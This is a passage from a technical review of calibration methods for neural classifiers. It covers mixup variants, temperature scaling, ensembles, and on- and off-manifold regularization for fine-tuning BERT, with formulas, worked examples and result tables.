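$$\frac{1}{K} + \Bigl(1-\frac{1}{K}\Bigr)m.$$

For three equally common classes and α = 0.4, the largest label weight in a mixed example averages 0.333 + 0.667 × 0.84 = 0.89. The average would be 0.96 at α = 0.1 and 0.83 at α = 1.

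Mixing labels is closely related to label smoothing. *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses an earlier result to split mixup into two parts. One part shrinks every input and label towards the training set average, and the other adds random noise that averages to zero. With three balanced classes and α = 0.4, the shrunken label is (0.89, 0.05, 0.05), which is what label smoothing would produce by moving about 0.11 of the probability from the correct class to the other two.

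Label smoothing applies its softened targets to real examples, while mixup applies its targets to mixtures. A 70/30 mixture of examples from two classes has a target confidence of 0.7, but that target doesn't directly limit the model's confidence on either original example.

The CIFAR-10 results confirm this. With ten classes and α = 0.4, the average top share is 0.86. ECE is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so a network with 96.2% accuracy and an ECE of 1.9% must have an average confidence of at least 94%. At α = 1, the average top share is only 0.78, but the same reasoning gives an average confidence of at least 86%.

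Confidence on real inputs still fell at α = 1, which the distribution of mixing weights may explain. At α = 0.4, about 19% of mixtures take more than 99% of their weight from one example, so the network often trains on nearly real inputs with nearly full labels. At α = 1, only 2% of mixtures are this close to a real example. The network then has to generalize from heavily blended inputs to real ones, and it carries over some of its low confidence. Thulasidasan and colleagues also attribute the drop to manifold intrusion, which becomes more likely as α grows.

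### When lower confidence helps

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, studied a case simple enough for exact proofs. There are two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Each input $x$ is a vector of $p$ numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\theta^*$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The classifier estimates the unknown vector $\theta^*$ by averaging its $n$ training examples, after reversing the sign of those in class −1:

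$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i, \qquad P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\hat\theta^\top x/\sigma^2}}$$

If $\hat\theta$ equaled $\theta^*$, these probabilities would be correct. But each of the $p$ entries of $\hat\theta$ contains a small random error, and the errors make the vector longer. A longer vector produces larger logits, so the classifier is overconfident. The problem is worst when there are many dimensions and few examples.

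Zhang and colleagues proved that mixup with suitable weights reduces ECE when $p$ is comparable to $n$. When $p$ is tiny compared with $n$, mixup with any fixed distribution of weights increases ECE once there is enough data. They also proved that mixup still helps after a domain shift that moves the class means slightly.

A short calculation explains both main results. With balanced classes, mixup multiplies $\hat\theta$ by $(\alpha+1)/(2\alpha+1)$, which is the same as dividing the logits by a temperature. With many examples, it is also possible to work out the temperature that would calibrate the classifier:

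$$T_{\text{mixup}} = \frac{2\alpha+1}{\alpha+1}, \qquad T_{\text{ideal}} \approx 1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2}\cdot\frac{p}{n}$$

Let $\sigma$ and the length of $\theta^*$ both be 1. With half as many dimensions as examples, the ideal temperature is 1.5, and mixup with α = 1 divides the logits by exactly this amount. With one dimension per hundred examples, the ideal temperature is 1.01, but mixup still divides the logits by 1.5, which makes a nearly perfect classifier underconfident. In this simple case, mixup is temperature scaling with a temperature set by α rather than by held-out data.

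Experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 agreed with the theory. Zhang and colleagues varied the width and depth of simple networks and found that mixup at α = 1 reduced ECE in the larger networks but could raise it in small ones. BERT has far more weights than its fine-tuning tasks have labelled examples, so by analogy mixup should help when fine-tuning it. The analogy is loose because the proofs concern a linear classifier that learns by averaging, while fine-tuning adjusts a deep network already trained on billions of words.

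### Overlapping classes

*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) describes a case in which mixup can do something that temperature scaling cannot do at any temperature. In that case, mixup does more than rescale the logits, so temperature scaling does not make it unnecessary.

In the simplest example, the inputs are points on a line and the classes come in pairs. Each class spreads evenly over an interval of length 1. The two intervals in a pair overlap, while different pairs are far apart. With four classes and a shift of 0.4 between the members of each pair, class 1 covers 0 to 1, class 2 covers 0.4 to 1.4, class 3 covers 4 to 5, and class 4 covers 4.4 to 5.4. A point at 0.2 must belong to class 1. A point at 0.7 is equally likely to belong to class 1 or class 2.

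Suppose a network fits every training label with near certainty. In the overlap, training examples of the two classes are randomly mixed, so the network's prediction at a new point depends on which example is closest. For simplicity, assume it always gives its predicted class a logit of 10 and the other three a logit of 0. It is right half the time in the overlap, which holds 60% of the data, and always right elsewhere, so its accuracy is 70%.

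The best temperature for this network is about 5.1, which gives the favoured class a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. The table compares this with the prediction that minimises the mixup loss, assuming plenty of data, evenly distributed mixing weights and mixing only within a pair of classes.

| Point | True probabilities | Network, if it favours class 1 | With the best temperature | Mixup |
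|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | nearly (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.94, 0.06, 0, 0) |
| 0.7 | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | nearly (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) |

The temperature lowers confidence equally at both points because the network's logits don't indicate which one is ambiguous. Mixup produces different confidence at the two points because mixtures at 0.7 carry equal amounts of both labels on average, while nearly all of the label at 0.2 comes from class 1. The 0.06 for class 2 at 0.2 is an error caused by mixtures of the two classes that fall where only class 1 occurs.

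With the best temperature, every prediction has a confidence of 0.7 and 70% are right, so ECE is zero. Chidambaram and Ge's theorems use a stricter measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares all the predicted probabilities with the true ones.

At 0.7, class 2 has a true probability of one half. Raising the temperature can lift its predicted probability to at most $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of classes. That is 0.25 with four classes but only 0.01 with a hundred. If $s$ is the shift between the two classes in a pair, the average divergence after temperature scaling is at least proportional to

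$$\Bigl(1 - s - \frac{1}{k}\Bigr)\log k.$$

Guessing all classes equally also gives an error that grows with $\log k$, so with many classes temperature scaling is no better in this sense than guessing. This is true even if someone chooses the temperature knowing the true probabilities. With mixup, the error provably stays below a constant, however much the classes overlap.

The result for temperature scaling requires a network that fits every training label by a logit margin of more than $\log k$ and whose logit for that label barely changes near the training point. Its other logits must stay within a constant distance of each other. The classes must be roughly balanced, and each may overlap only a few others. The result for mixup also requires wide gaps between classes that don't overlap, and it assumes that the network makes no near-certain predictions where no mixture reaches.

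Mixtures of two examples can cover the whole region between them on a line, but in a plane they cover only a line segment, which has no area, so the mixup loss doesn't constrain the model's predictions at most points. For data with $d$ dimensions, Chidambaram and Ge therefore use *d-Mixup*, which mixes $d+1$ nearby examples. In a plane, the mixtures of three examples fill a triangle. For BERT's 768-dimensional sentence vectors, d-Mixup would require mixing 769 texts at once. Chidambaram and Ge accept that this is impractical and conjecture that mixing two examples is enough for real neural networks.

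They then tested the idea on two overlapping clouds of points in 300 dimensions. With little overlap, ordinary training plus temperature scaling had an ECE of 4.1%, better than mixup's 11.6%. With more overlap, that method's ECE was 40.5%, compared with 14.8% for mixup and 5.5% for mixing five examples at a time. On image datasets, they created overlap by pairing classes and switching a share of the training labels within each pair. With half the CIFAR-10 labels switched, test cross-entropy was 5.95 with temperature scaling and 1.77 with mixup.

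These experiments probably exaggerate mixup's advantage, because the fitted temperatures seem to have been far too low. A very high temperature gives every class the same probability, which produces a cross-entropy of 2.30 with ten classes and 0.69 with two, whatever the data. A well-fitted temperature shouldn't do much worse than that. Yet the cross-entropy after temperature scaling was 5.95 on CIFAR-10 and 3.73 on the two clouds. The theorem doesn't depend on these experiments, but they provide little evidence about how mixup compares with a well-fitted temperature.

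### Underconfidence in ensembles

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. This usually makes predictions more accurate and, where the networks disagree, less confident. Mixup also lowers confidence, so combining the two can make predictions underconfident.

In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) added mixup at α = 1 to three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All three became more accurate but worse calibrated. Individual networks trained with mixup were underconfident, and their ensemble was even more so. Label smoothing caused the same problem. They argue that soft labels are a crude substitute for an ensemble, because a single network has no other way to represent uncertainty about its own predictions, while an ensemble already represents it through disagreement among its members.

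Their remedy, *CAMixup*, decides class by class whether to use mixup. After each pass over the data, it compares accuracy with average confidence on held-out examples of each class. The next pass uses mixup only for classes on which the ensemble is overconfident. On CIFAR-10, CAMixup used mixup for cats and dogs in more than 80% of passes, but for cars and ships, which are easier to recognise, in fewer than 10%. For one kind of ensemble, CAMixup reduced ECE to less than a fifth of its value with ordinary mixup, and accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points.

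The extra caution helped on damaged images, where networks tend to be overconfident. In one set of experiments, the ensembles also trained on randomly altered images. Adding mixup raised their ECE on the normal CIFAR-100 test set from 3.0% to 4.2%, but lowered it from 7.1% to 4.8% on a version with blur, noise and other damage. CAMixup had the lowest ECE on both, at 2.4% and 4.4%.

### Mixup followed by temperature scaling

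A temperature below 1 raises confidence, so it seems that temperature scaling could correct mixup's underconfidence while keeping its accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested this combination on four image datasets, with four networks and three values of α.

Before temperature scaling, mixup had a lower ECE than ordinary training in nearly 60% of comparisons. After temperature scaling, it had a higher ECE in about 82%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, mixup with α = 1 reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 20.7% to 5.0%. Temperature scaling then reduced the ECE to 1.4% for the ordinary network and 2.3% for the mixup network. Most of the differences after scaling were under one percentage point. With α = 0.1 on CIFAR-100, however, mixup kept a lower ECE after scaling on all four networks.

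Wang and colleagues blame the softened labels, and tested this by changing one part of mixup at a time. Mixing only the labels led to much higher ECE after temperature scaling, while mixing only the images, or only images from the same class, did not. However, the last two versions were less accurate than full mixup.

A single temperature can't correct a network that is underconfident on some inputs and overconfident on others. Suppose a mixup network has a confidence of 0.90 on easy inputs, where it is right 99% of the time, and 0.75 on hard inputs, where it is right 60% of the time. A temperature below 1 would improve calibration on the easy inputs but worsen it on the hard ones, and a temperature above 1 would do the opposite. Softened labels could cause this pattern if they lower confidence mainly where the network would otherwise be almost certain. In the Gaussian case, by contrast,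 mixup and a temperature had the same effect, so a fitted temperature would have removed any difference between mixup and ordinary training.

To keep the mixed inputs without the soft labels, Wang and colleagues developed *mixup inference in training* (MIT). It mixes the same two examples, $a$ and $b$, twice, with different weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. If the network's outputs change linearly along the line between the examples, the two results $f_1$ and $f_2$ are enough to work out the output for each original:

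$$\hat f_a = \frac{(1-\lambda_2)f_1 - (1-\lambda_1)f_2}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}, \qquad \hat f_b = \frac{\lambda_1 f_2 - \lambda_2 f_1}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}$$

For example, if one class's logit is 4.2 with $\lambda_1 = 0.8$ and 2.6 with $\lambda_2 = 0.4$, the recovered logits are (0.6 × 4.2 − 0.2 × 2.6)/0.4 = 5 for $a$ and (0.8 × 2.6 − 0.4 × 4.2)/0.4 = 1 for $b$. MIT then trains the model by comparing these recovered outputs with the unmixed labels. The two weights shouldn't be too close, because dividing by a small difference would magnify any departure from linearity.

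They also tried the same separation at test time, on networks already trained with mixup. This improved calibration but was no better than an ordinary ensemble using the same computation.

### Mixing similar examples more strongly

Bouniot and colleagues confirmed the problem with temperature scaling and proposed a different solution. They argue that mixed labels are most likely to be wrong when the two examples are far apart, since the points between them may belong to neither class. To check this, they blended 10,000 pairs of test images and used an ordinary network to classify the results. The network predicted either of the two original classes less often as the distance between the images increased. In another experiment, training only on pairs closer than the median distance gave better calibration than training only on pairs further apart.

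Leaving out distant pairs altogether reduces the variety of the training data and can lower accuracy. Their method, *Similarity Kernel Mixup*, keeps every pair but mixes distant ones less. It draws the mixing weight from a Beta(τ, τ) distribution, where

$$\tau = \tau_{\max}\exp\left(-\frac{\bar d - 1}{2\tau_{\text{std}}^2}\right).$$

Here $\bar d$ is the squared distance between the two examples' internal vectors, divided by the batch average. With the usual settings, $\tau_{\max} = 1$ and $\tau_{\text{std}} = 0.25$, a pair at the average gets τ = 1. At half the average, τ is about 55 and the mixture is close to half and half. At 1.5 times the average, τ is 0.02 and one example supplies almost all of the mixture.

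They compared this method with ordinary mixup, MIT and *RankMixup*. Noh, Park and colleagues (2023) were also concerned that a mixed label may not describe the mixed input accurately, so *RankMixup* uses the mixing weights to teach the network how its confidence should rank across different inputs. The table gives Bouniot and colleagues' results for a 101-layer network, with ECE in percent before and after temperature scaling.

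| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.30 → 0.58 | 14.33 → 1.82 | 4.03 → 1.62 |
| Mixup | 2.20 → 1.47 | 5.77 → 2.58 | 5.49 → 1.93 |
| RankMixup | 2.87 → 0.70 | 11.69 → 2.12 | 13.85 → 1.48 |
| MIT | 2.30 → 0.93 | 9.55 → 2.39 | 7.86 → 1.52 |
| Similarity Kernel Mixup | 2.20 → 0.47 | 2.23 → 1.11 | 3.04 → 1.06 |

After temperature scaling, ordinary mixup has a higher ECE than ordinary training on all three datasets. MIT has a lower ECE than mixup on all three but beats ordinary training only on Tiny-ImageNet. Similarity Kernel Mixup has the lowest ECE on each dataset, although its lead over ordinary training on CIFAR-10 is only 0.11 points. It is also one to four points more accurate than ordinary training on each dataset, a gain that temperature scaling can't produce.

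The differences Bouniot and colleagues report were larger on damaged images. On damaged versions of CIFAR-100, ECE without temperature scaling was 32.0% with ordinary training, 17.7% with mixup and 9.9% with Similarity Kernel Mixup.

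## On-manifold and off-manifold smoothing for BERT classifiers

Similarity Kernel Mixup mixes distant pairs of examples less, but it still places every mixture on the straight line between the two examples. Kong and colleagues had already introduced a method for fine-tuning BERT in 2020 that instead makes small, directed shifts to a single text and trains on both on-manifold and off-manifold samples.

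### The loss

The shifts apply to BERT's input embeddings. A newsgroup post in these experiments has up to 150 tokens and each token has 768 entries, so the input $x$ is a block of up to 115,200 numbers. If $p(x)$ stands for the predicted probabilities, $y$ for the correct class, $x'$ for the on-manifold sample and $x''$ for the off-manifold sample, the loss for one text is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda_{\text{on}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(y' \,\|\, p(x')\bigr) - \lambda_{\text{off}}\, H\bigl(p(x'')\bigr).$$

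The cross-entropy on the real text, $-\log p_y(x)$, is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ compares the prediction for $x'$ with a soft label $y'$ and is zero only when they match. The loss subtracts the entropy $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is largest when all classes have the same probability, so training pushes the prediction for $x''$ towards a uniform distribution. Kong and colleagues set both weights, $\lambda_{\text{on}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{off}}$, to 1.

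To make the on-manifold sample, the method picks a random partner text $\tilde x$ with label $\tilde y$ and solves

$$x' = \underset{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \delta_{\text{on}}}{\arg\min}\; D\bigl(f(x'), f(\tilde x)\bigr), \qquad y' = 0.9\,y + 0.1\,\tilde y.$$

Here $f$ maps an input to its BERT features, and $D$ is a distance between two sets of features. The condition under the minimum limits the change in each entry of $x$ to at most $\delta_{\text{on}}$, which is 0.0001. So $x'$ is the input near $x$ whose features are closest to the partner's. If both texts have the same class, all of the label's probability stays on that class. Otherwise it is split between only the two texts' classes.

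The off-manifold sample has no partner. It maximises the cross-entropy for the correct class:

$$x'' = \underset{\lVert x''-x\rVert_\infty = \delta_{\text{off}}}{\arg\max}\; -\log p_y(x'')$$

The entry that moves furthest must move by exactly $\delta_{\text{off}}$, which is 0.001, ten times the limit for the on-manifold sample.

### One training step

Solving these two problems exactly would take many steps for every batch. Kong and colleagues found that a single step from a random starting point was enough. Their algorithm repeats the following procedure:

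1. Draw a batch of texts and pair each one with a random text from the same batch.
2. Add a random number between $-\delta_{\text{on}}$ and $\delta_{\text{on}}$ to every entry of $x$.
3. Work out, for every entry, whether raising or lowering it would bring the features closer to the partner's, and move it by $\delta_{\text{on}}$ in that direction.
4. Pull back any entry that is now more than $\delta_{\text{on}}$ from its original value. This gives $x'$, with the 0.9/0.1 label.
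5. Start again from $x$ with random numbers up to $\delta_{\text{off}}$, move every entry by $\delta_{\text{off}}$ in the direction that raises the loss, and cut the shift back to size $\delta_{\text{off}}$. This gives $x''$.
6. Compute the loss on $x$, $x'$ and $x''$ and update the network's weights.

Each update takes about five forward and backward passes through BERT, compared with one in ordinary fine-tuning. Finding each of the two directions takes one pass, and training on the three inputs takes three.

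As a toy example, let the input $x = (3, 1)$ belong to class 1 and its partner $(1, 3)$ to class 2, and use the two numbers in each input as both its features and its logits. Step sizes of 0.1 and 1 keep the ratio of ten but make the shifts large enough to see.

For the on-manifold sample, say the random start is (3.04, 0.94). Lowering the first entry and raising the second turns the vector towards the partner, so the step leads to (2.94, 1.04). Both entries are within 0.1 of their original values, so neither needs to be pulled back. The cosine similarity with the partner, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, has risen from 0.60 to 0.61. The label is (0.9, 0.1).

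For the off-manifold sample, suppose the random start is (2.6, 0.7). The loss for class 1 grows when the first entry falls and the second rises, so the sample moves to (1.6, 1.7). The first entry is now 1.4 below its original value, so the algorithm pulls it back to 2.0. The classifier's probability for class 1 is 0.88 at the original point and 0.57 at (2.0, 1.7). The entropy term pushes the latter probability further towards 0.5.

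Both samples move in the same direction here because, with two numbers and two classes, the direction towards the partner is also the direction of higher loss. With 115,200 numbers and 20 classes, these two directions can be very different.

Kong and colleagues call $D$ the "cosine distance" but give the formula for cosine similarity, which is larger for vectors that are closer together. Minimising it would move the sample away from its partner. In the toy example, the on-manifold sample would end up at (3.1, 0.9), with a similarity of 0.57, while its label still moved towards the partner's class. The preprint and the conference version contain the same formula. Kong and colleagues describe the sample as an interpolation between two texts, so they almost certainly meant one minus the similarity, and implementations based on the paper should use that.

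### Datasets and competing methods

Kong and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT on posts from 20 newsgroups, scientific articles from Web of Science in 134 categories, and Yahoo Answers questions on 10 topics. They tested each collection in two ways. In the first, they trained on all classes and used film reviews as the foreign inputs for the newsgroups, news articles for Web of Science, and Yelp reviews for Yahoo. In the second, which is harder, they left some classes out of training and used texts from those classes as the foreign inputs. Every result in these six settings is an average over five random seeds.

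The training sets contained only 7,010 to 22,552 texts. The Yahoo set included just 2,000 of the 140,000 training questions available per topic. The paper attributes BERT's overconfidence to scarce labels, so the gains may not carry over to tasks with plenty of labelled data.

The comparison included input mixup, mixup of BERT's last-layer features, label smoothing, and three other methods. An *entropy penalty* rewards uncertain predictions on the real training texts. *Virtual adversarial training* looks for small shifts that change the prediction and trains the network to keep its prediction the same under them. *Monte Carlo dropout* switches off random parts of the network at test time and averages ten predictions. Kong and colleagues tuned most of these methods separately for each dataset, choosing the settings with the lowest ECE on held-out data, but used the same settings for their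 own method on every dataset.

### Calibration on familiar texts

The table gives the ECE in percent. The numbers in the headings are the numbers of classes in training.

| Training method | Newsgroups, 15 | Newsgroups, 20 | Web of Science, 100 | Web of Science, 134 | Yahoo, 8 | Yahoo, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 9.24 | 11.61 | 6.81 | 6.74 | 10.11 | 10.54 |
| Input mixup | 5.98 | 9.02 | 4.72 | 4.21 | 4.60 | 5.18 |
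| Hidden-state mixup | 5.04 | 7.78 | 6.48 | 6.68 | 7.01 | 6.07 |
| Label smoothing | 4.35 | 6.15 | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.89 | 3.61 |
| Entropy penalty | 7.16 | 6.10 | 3.74 | 3.35 | 3.42 | 2.96 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 9.07 | 11.28 | 7.27 | 6.76 | 10.96 | 7.92 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 6.88 | 9.17 | 4.00 | 3.55 | 6.54 | 6.72 |
| On- and off-manifold | 3.69 | 4.43 | 3.24 | 3.04 | 3.03 | 3.42 |

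The manifold method has the lowest ECE in five of the six settings, and only the entropy penalty beats it on the full Yahoo set. It also has lower ECE than temperature scaling in all six. Its ECE is much lower than plain BERT's in every setting, but differs from that of the best competing training method by less than 0.7 points except on the full newsgroup set. Its accuracy stays within 0.4 points of plain BERT's.

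Both kinds of mixup reduce ECE in all six settings, but neither is the best competing method in any of them. Hidden-state mixup hardly helps on Web of Science. As with senMixup, no layer of BERT processes the mixture, which may be why the effect of hidden-state mixup is so uneven.

Kong and colleagues tested their method's lead with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired runs, and reported significant differences from the other methods with two exceptions, both involving the entropy penalty. They give the significance level as 0.5, probably a misprint for the usual 0.05. Five pairs of runs can't provide strong evidence with this test, because even if the method wins all five, the p-value is 0.03 for a one-sided test and 0.06 for a two-sided one.

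### Detecting foreign inputs

Researchers usually use AUROC to measure how well low confidence identifies out-of-distribution inputs. AUROC is the probability that a random in-distribution text gets higher confidence than a random out-of-distribution one. Kong and colleagues object that AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a badly overconfident classifier can get a perfect score.

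They illustrate this with two classifiers that both give two familiar texts confidences of 0.90 and 0.95. The first gives two foreign texts 0.80 and 0.85, while the second gives them 0.10 and 0.15. Both have an AUROC of 1. But the first classifier is overconfident, so it needs a threshold between 0.85 and 0.90 to separate the foreign texts from the familiar ones, and nobody would pick that range without seeing foreign examples. The second works with any threshold between 0.15 and 0.90.

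Their own score is the *normalized bounded area under the calibration curve* (NBAUCC). It averages the detection quality over 50 thresholds up to a limit, usually 0.5:

$$\text{NBAUCC}_{0.5} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} F_1(0.01\,i)$$

$F_1(\tau)$ is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged texts that are foreign and the share of foreign texts that are flagged at threshold $\tau$. In the example, the overconfident classifier flags nothing at any threshold below 0.5 and scores 0. The other classifier flags nothing at thresholds up to 0.10, one of the two foreign texts between 0.10 and 0.15 ($F_1$ = 0.67), and both above 0.15 ($F_1$ = 1), so it scores about 0.77.

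The next table gives this score in percent for foreign inputs. The bottom row is the score a classifier would get if its confidence were barely above $1/K$ on every text, familiar or foreign. It is calculated from the sizes of the test sets, not taken from the experiments.

| Training method | Newsgroups, 15 (unseen groups) | Newsgroups, 20 (film reviews) | Web of Science, 100 (unseen fields) | Web of Science, 134 (news) | Yahoo, 8 (unseen topics) | Yahoo, 10 (Yelp) |
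|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 2.66 | 21.65 | 23.12 | 49.84 | 8.35 | 13.88 |
| Input mixup | 5.86 | 31.84 | 26.77 | 58.02 | 11.62 | 19.84 |
| Hidden-state mixup | 2.36 | 26.08 | 24.08 | 51.39 | 10.08 | 22.41 |
| Entropy penalty | 8.78 | 47.00 | 27.73 | 56.67 | 13.78 | 23.47 |
| On- and off-manifold | 9.69 | 63.92 | 35.60 | 71.13 | 14.94 | 29.40 |
| Minimal confidence everywhere | 32.4 | 29.3 | 40.0 | 44.7 | 25.3 | 44.7 |

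Among the trained models, the manifold method scores highest in every setting, by a wide margin on film reviews and news. Unseen newsgroups are much harder to detect. A score of 9.69% means most posts from those groups still get a confidence well above the thresholds.

The bottom row shows a weakness of NBAUCC. In the 15-newsgroup setting, 1,699 of the 7,532 test posts are foreign. A classifier with minimal confidence flags every test post as foreign at any threshold from 0.07 upwards, which gives an $F_1$ of 0.37 each time and an average of 32.4%. This classifier can't tell a foreign post from a familiar one, yet it beats every trained model in four of the six settings. It could have the same accuracy as plain BERT, but its ECE would be about 81%. NBAUCC therefore rewards lower confidence on all texts as well as better separation, so it needs to be read alongside ECE.

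The manifold method improves both scores, so it doesn't simply lower confidence at random. But Kong and colleagues don't report AUROC for the trained models, so we can't tell how much better the method separates foreign texts from familiar ones. That separation would matter more to a user who has some foreign examples for choosing a threshold. They also tuned the competing methods for ECE rather than for detection, which may have lowered those methods' detection scores.

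The same score can measure how well low confidence identifies a classifier's own mistakes on familiar texts. The manifold method again came first in all six settings. It raised the score from 2.30% to 9.10% on the 15 newsgroups and from 20.52% to 30.80% on the full Web of Science set.

### What each term contributes

Kong and colleagues also trained BERT with only one of the two added terms. The table compares these results on the newsgroup data with those for label smoothing and the entropy penalty. "Detection" is NBAUCC for foreign inputs, and all values are percentages.

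| Training method | ECE, 15 groups | Accuracy, 15 groups | Detection, unseen groups | ECE, 20 groups | Accuracy, 20 groups | Detection, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 9.24 | 87.42 | 2.66 | 11.61 | 84.55 | 21.65 |
| Label smoothing | 4.35 | 87.54 | 5.70 | 6.15 | 85.02 | 41.08 |
| On-manifold only, step 0.00001 | 4.69 | 87.61 | 3.83 | 6.35 | 85.39 | 35.70 |
| On-manifold only, step 0.0001 | 4.48 | 87.93 | 5.33 | 6.76 | 85.12 | 43.87 |
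| On-manifold only, step 0.001 | 3.52 | 88.29 | 7.39 | 4.43 | 85.69 | 38.00 |
| On-manifold only, step 0.01 | 2.77 | 88.73 | 7.94 | 5.00 | 85.60 | 35.80 |
| Entropy penalty | 7.16 | 87.67 | 8.78 | 6.10 | 84.83 | 47.00 |
| Off-manifold only | 6.51 | 86.48 | 6.22 | 7.98 | 83.90 | 55.40 |
| Both terms | 3.69 | 87.44 | 9.69 | 4.43 | 84.53 | 63.92 |

On familiar texts, the on-manifold term accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. With a step of 0.01, the on-manifold term alone reaches an ECE of 2.77% on the 15 groups, compared with 3.69% for both terms, and its accuracy is 1.3 points higher. On all 20 groups, a step of 0.001 matches the ECE of both terms and is again more accurate. This comparison somewhat favors the on-manifold term, because it uses the best of four step sizes, chosen after seeing the results. At the default step of 0.0001, adding the off-manifold term lowers ECE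 from 4.48% to 3.69% on the 15 groups and from 6.76% to 4.43% on all 20.

The rows with the smallest steps look very much like label smoothing because, when the step is close to zero, $x'$ is practically the original text. The network is then trained on the same text with two labels, the one-hot label and the soft 0.9/0.1 label. Partners are random, so with 20 equally common classes the soft label gives the correct class 0.905 on average, and the average of the two labels gives it 0.9525. The other 19 classes share the remaining 0.0475. This matches label smoothing with a share of about 0.05, one of the two label-smoothing settings that Kong and colleagues tried.

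So at the default step size, the softened label can explain nearly all of what the on-manifold term achieves on its own. The direction of the shift probably matters little there, and even shifting away from the partner might have given about the same score. Virtual adversarial training is consistent with this, since it also smooths the predictions around each text but doesn't soften the labels, and it barely changes ECE in most settings.

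At steps of 0.001 and 0.01, the term gives clearly lower ECE than label smoothing, so the shift itself seems to improve calibration. The ablation doesn't include a run with the same soft labels and random shifts, which would show whether the direction towards the partner is responsible.

The off-manifold term on its own is mainly useful for detection. It raises the score for film reviews from 21.65% to 55.40% but lowers accuracy by 0.65 points. On the 15 groups, it lowers accuracy by 0.94 points. The entropy penalty rewards the same kind of uncertainty, but on the unshifted texts. It scores 47.00% on film reviews, so much of the gain doesn't depend on shifting the text. For unseen newsgroups, the entropy penalty scores 8.78% and the off-manifold term 6.22%.

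Kong and colleagues conclude that the off-manifold term matters less for detecting foreign texts from a similar source. Their evidence is that removing it lowers detection of film reviews from 63.92% to 43.87%, but detection of unseen newsgroups only from 9.69% to 7.94%. These figures come from different step sizes. With a step of 0.0001 in both cases, the score for unseen newsgroups falls to 5.33%, a larger relative drop than for film reviews. Using both terms gives the best detection in both settings, and the evidence that they have separate roles is weaker than the paper suggests.

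### Choosing the step sizes

Accuracy, ECE and detection were stable when the on-manifold step $\delta_{\text{on}}$ was between 0.00001 and 0.01, and accuracy began to fall above 0.1. The share of the label given to the partner's class mainly affects ECE, which rises when the share exceeds 0.2.

The off-manifold step size needs more careful tuning. If it is too large, the model can easily distinguish the shifted inputs from real ones, and training on them no longer helps it detect out-of-distribution texts. If it is too small, the model becomes underconfident on real texts and ECE rises sharply.

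The loss explains the underconfidence. Suppose all three inputs were at the same point, with 20 equally common classes. The cross-entropy would be lowest at a confidence of 1, the on-manifold term at about 0.9 and the entropy term at 0.05. Their sum would be lowest at about 0.56, even if the text's label were certain. The network can avoid this compromise only by making different predictions for $x$ and $x''$, which requires enough distance between them. A shift of 0.001 per entry can be enough because it changes up to 115,200 entries, each in the direction that affects the loss.

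The entropy term trains the network to lose confidence quickly when the input moves in a harmful direction. Kong and colleagues expect the on-manifold samples to make the model smoother around each text and so more robust to noise, but the off-manifold samples work against that smoothness. The experiments don't include typos or attacks, so they can't show which effect is stronger. They also don't include domain shift.

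### Do the off-manifold samples leave the manifold?

Kong and colleagues rely on image research for the claim that the direction of rising loss points out of the data manifold. Research on text gives the claim some support. The research institute VinAI reports that adversarial examples left the manifold of natural text in its experiments, and it developed a defence based on this finding. But VinAI studied *contextualized* embeddings, the vectors a model computes for words in their context, while Kong and colleagues create off-manifold samples by shifting the input embeddings. VinAI's result therefore supports the claim only indirectly.

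The distinction between on-manifold and off-manifold samples is hard to maintain at the input, because almost any small shift of a token embedding produces an input that no text could produce. Strictly, then, the on-manifold samples are off the manifold too. More loosely, both kinds are close to it, since even a shift of 0.001 per entry is far smaller than the effect of replacing a word. If token embeddings don't lie on a smooth surface, as Robinson and colleagues found for four other language models, there may be no clear boundary between on-manifold and off-manifold inputs.

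In practice, on-manifold and off-manifold samples differ in the direction of the shift and the target output used in training, rather than in their distance from the real text. The on-manifold term reached its best ECE on the 15 newsgroups with a step of 0.01, ten times as far from the real text as the default off-manifold samples. Kong and colleagues also note that $\delta_{\text{on}}$ needn't be smaller than $\delta_{\text{off}}$.

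Lee, Lee and Yu (2021), in *Out-of-manifold Regularization in Contextual Embedding Space for Text Classification*, also fine-tuned BERT on synthetic embeddings, each built from two others. They did this to reach the part of the embedding space that no words can map to, whereas Kong and colleagues combine two texts to stay near the manifold.

It matters less whether these points are truly off the manifold if the uncertainty learned there carries over to out-of-distribution text, and the detection scores suggest that some of it does. It carries over much better to film reviews than to unseen newsgroups, which is a problem for detecting new topics in a familiar stream of text. It is still unclear whether the perturbations need to be adversarial, because random ones of the same size might make the classifier similarly cautious.

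## Mixing easy with hard examples, chosen by training dynamics and saliency

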